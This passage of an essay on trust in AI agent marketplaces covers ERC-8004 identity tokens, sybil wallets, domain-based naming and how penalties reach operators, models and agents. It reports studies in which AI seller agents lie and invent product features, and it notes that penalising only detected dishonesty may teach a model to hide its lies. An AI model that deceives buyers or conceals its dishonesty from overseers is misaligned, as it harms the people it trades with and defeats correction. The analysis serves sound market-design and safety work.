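An entry fee could replace the dues, but a fee high enough to deter a rich cheater may keep out honest players with less money. Friedman and Resnick also mention a bond that cheaters forfeit, which needs an authority to decide who has cheated. They prefer a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier, where a trusted intermediary issues each person one name per marketplace, using encryption so that it does not learn which name belongs to whom. For AI agents, the limit would have to apply to operators, since an operator can make any number of copies of an agent and each copy could claim its own name.

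Shen and colleagues found that people freely create agent identities. On BNB Chain, 264,877 wallets registered an average of 1.2 agents each, while on another network, Avalanche, 54 wallets averaged 33.5. A limit on registrations per wallet would not stop people who open a new wallet for every agent. Shen and colleagues think that many of the single-agent wallets are collecting free tokens that blockchain projects hand out, so these figures do not show that cheats are returning.

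A seller can also separate itself from its record without giving up its old name. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a forum proposal, comes from someone who runs one agent on three blockchains, where it has three identities and three reputations. Nothing on the blockchains proves that the identities belong to the same agent. A registration file can list an agent's other identities, but nobody verifies the list, and a seller can leave out an identity with bad ratings.

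Since ERC-8004 identities are tokens, a seller with bad ratings could also buy a name with good ones. Friedman and Resnick cite two models by Steven Tadelis. In one, less skilled sellers buy names from more skilled ones, which makes a good record less informative. But in the other, sellers who plan to quit keep behaving well because they can sell their names, which would help with the eBay problem of sellers who cheat just before they leave. The blockchain records each transfer, so a careful buyer can at least see that a name has changed hands.

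### Names tied to internet domains

Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents* describes an alternative without a blockchain. The service links each agent to an internet domain name, such as payments.example.com, and uses certificates and a public log so that other agents can check who they are communicating with. The specifications are still drafts, but developers can already run a trial version. The Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, plans to launch the service, according to Computer Weekly's *Linux Foundation details intent to launch Agent Name Service*.

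Domain names make it easier to see which agents belong to the same company. If a company runs ten agents under example.com, a buyer cheated by one of them can avoid all ten. With ERC-8004, the company could register each agent from a separate wallet, which would make the connection harder to see. But a company can also buy another domain, and verifying an agent's name doesn't show whether its claims are true.

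A related proposal, DNSid, aims to keep the party responsible for an agent traceable even after a domain changes hands (Domain Brief, *Ein halbes Dutzend Vorschläge will KI-Agenten ins Adressbuch des Internets schreiben*). Constantin (2026, *Vint Cerf wants to give AI agents an identity*) reports that Cerf, one of the inventors of the internet, is joining the project. Being able to trace the operator would help with partner control as well as partner choice, because a cheated buyer would know whom to pursue for compensation.

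### Different names, same model

A reliable name may not help a buyer that leaves one seller for another, because both may run on the same model. If nine of the ten sellers in a market run on a model that lies often, a buyer that leaves one of the nine and picks another seller at random has an 89 per cent chance of getting the same model. ERC-8004 does not require the registration file to name the model. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that an agent's identity should include its model or software version, operator, permitted tasks and evidence of its past behaviour.

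This would also reveal when an operator replaces the model behind a well-rated name. Otherwise the ratings may describe an agent that no longer exists, whereas a human seller rarely changes so completely.

If buyers knew which model an agent ran on, they could respond to one agent's lie by avoiding every agent on that model. That would give developers a reason to make their models honest. But honest operators using the model would also lose customers, much as generous people in Jiang and colleagues' market suffered because selectors could judge humans only as a group. Two agents on the same model can also behave very differently. In Tang and colleagues' market, adding one sentence to the instructions made the worst exaggerators fairly accurate. An agent's own record is therefore still useful when buyers know its model.

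### Who bears the penalty

A human seller who is fined for lying also decides whether to lie again. When an AI agent lies, the company that runs it pays the fine, but the agent writes the next listing, and a different company may have trained the agent's model.

The operator bears the loss of a deposit or a sale. It can then change the agent's instructions or switch to another model, but the agent itself may never learn of the loss. The sellers in Yang and colleagues' study saw their sales fall, but they kept inventing features until they received a note explaining what to change.

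A penalty can also affect the running agent if the operator or the marketplace records it in the agent's memory. The agent may then write its next listing differently without anyone changing the model. But the record doesn't affect the agent's copies unless they share that memory, and the operator can remove its effect by restarting the agent without the record.

Training can affect the most agents, because it can change every agent that runs on the new version of the model, including those whose operators never paid a penalty. It is also slower, and the developer needs evidence of lies, which operators and marketplaces may not share. If training penalises only detected dishonesty, the model may learn to hide its lies rather than stop lying.

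The cheated party's options also depend on who governs the agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings. In the first, one organisation governs all the agents, so it can change the instructions or memory of any that lie. In the second, several organisations share an environment with agreed rules, which could include fines or expulsion, but none can reconfigure another's agents. In the third, agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority.

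Reid and colleagues find that controls become harder for a single organisation to apply in each successive setting. ERC-8004 is designed for agents with no existing reason to trust one another, so it has to work in the third setting, where a buyer usually cannot change the seller's memory or training. The buyer can leave, or it can refuse to deal until the seller puts up a deposit, provided that both accept the same judge of whether the seller's claim was true.
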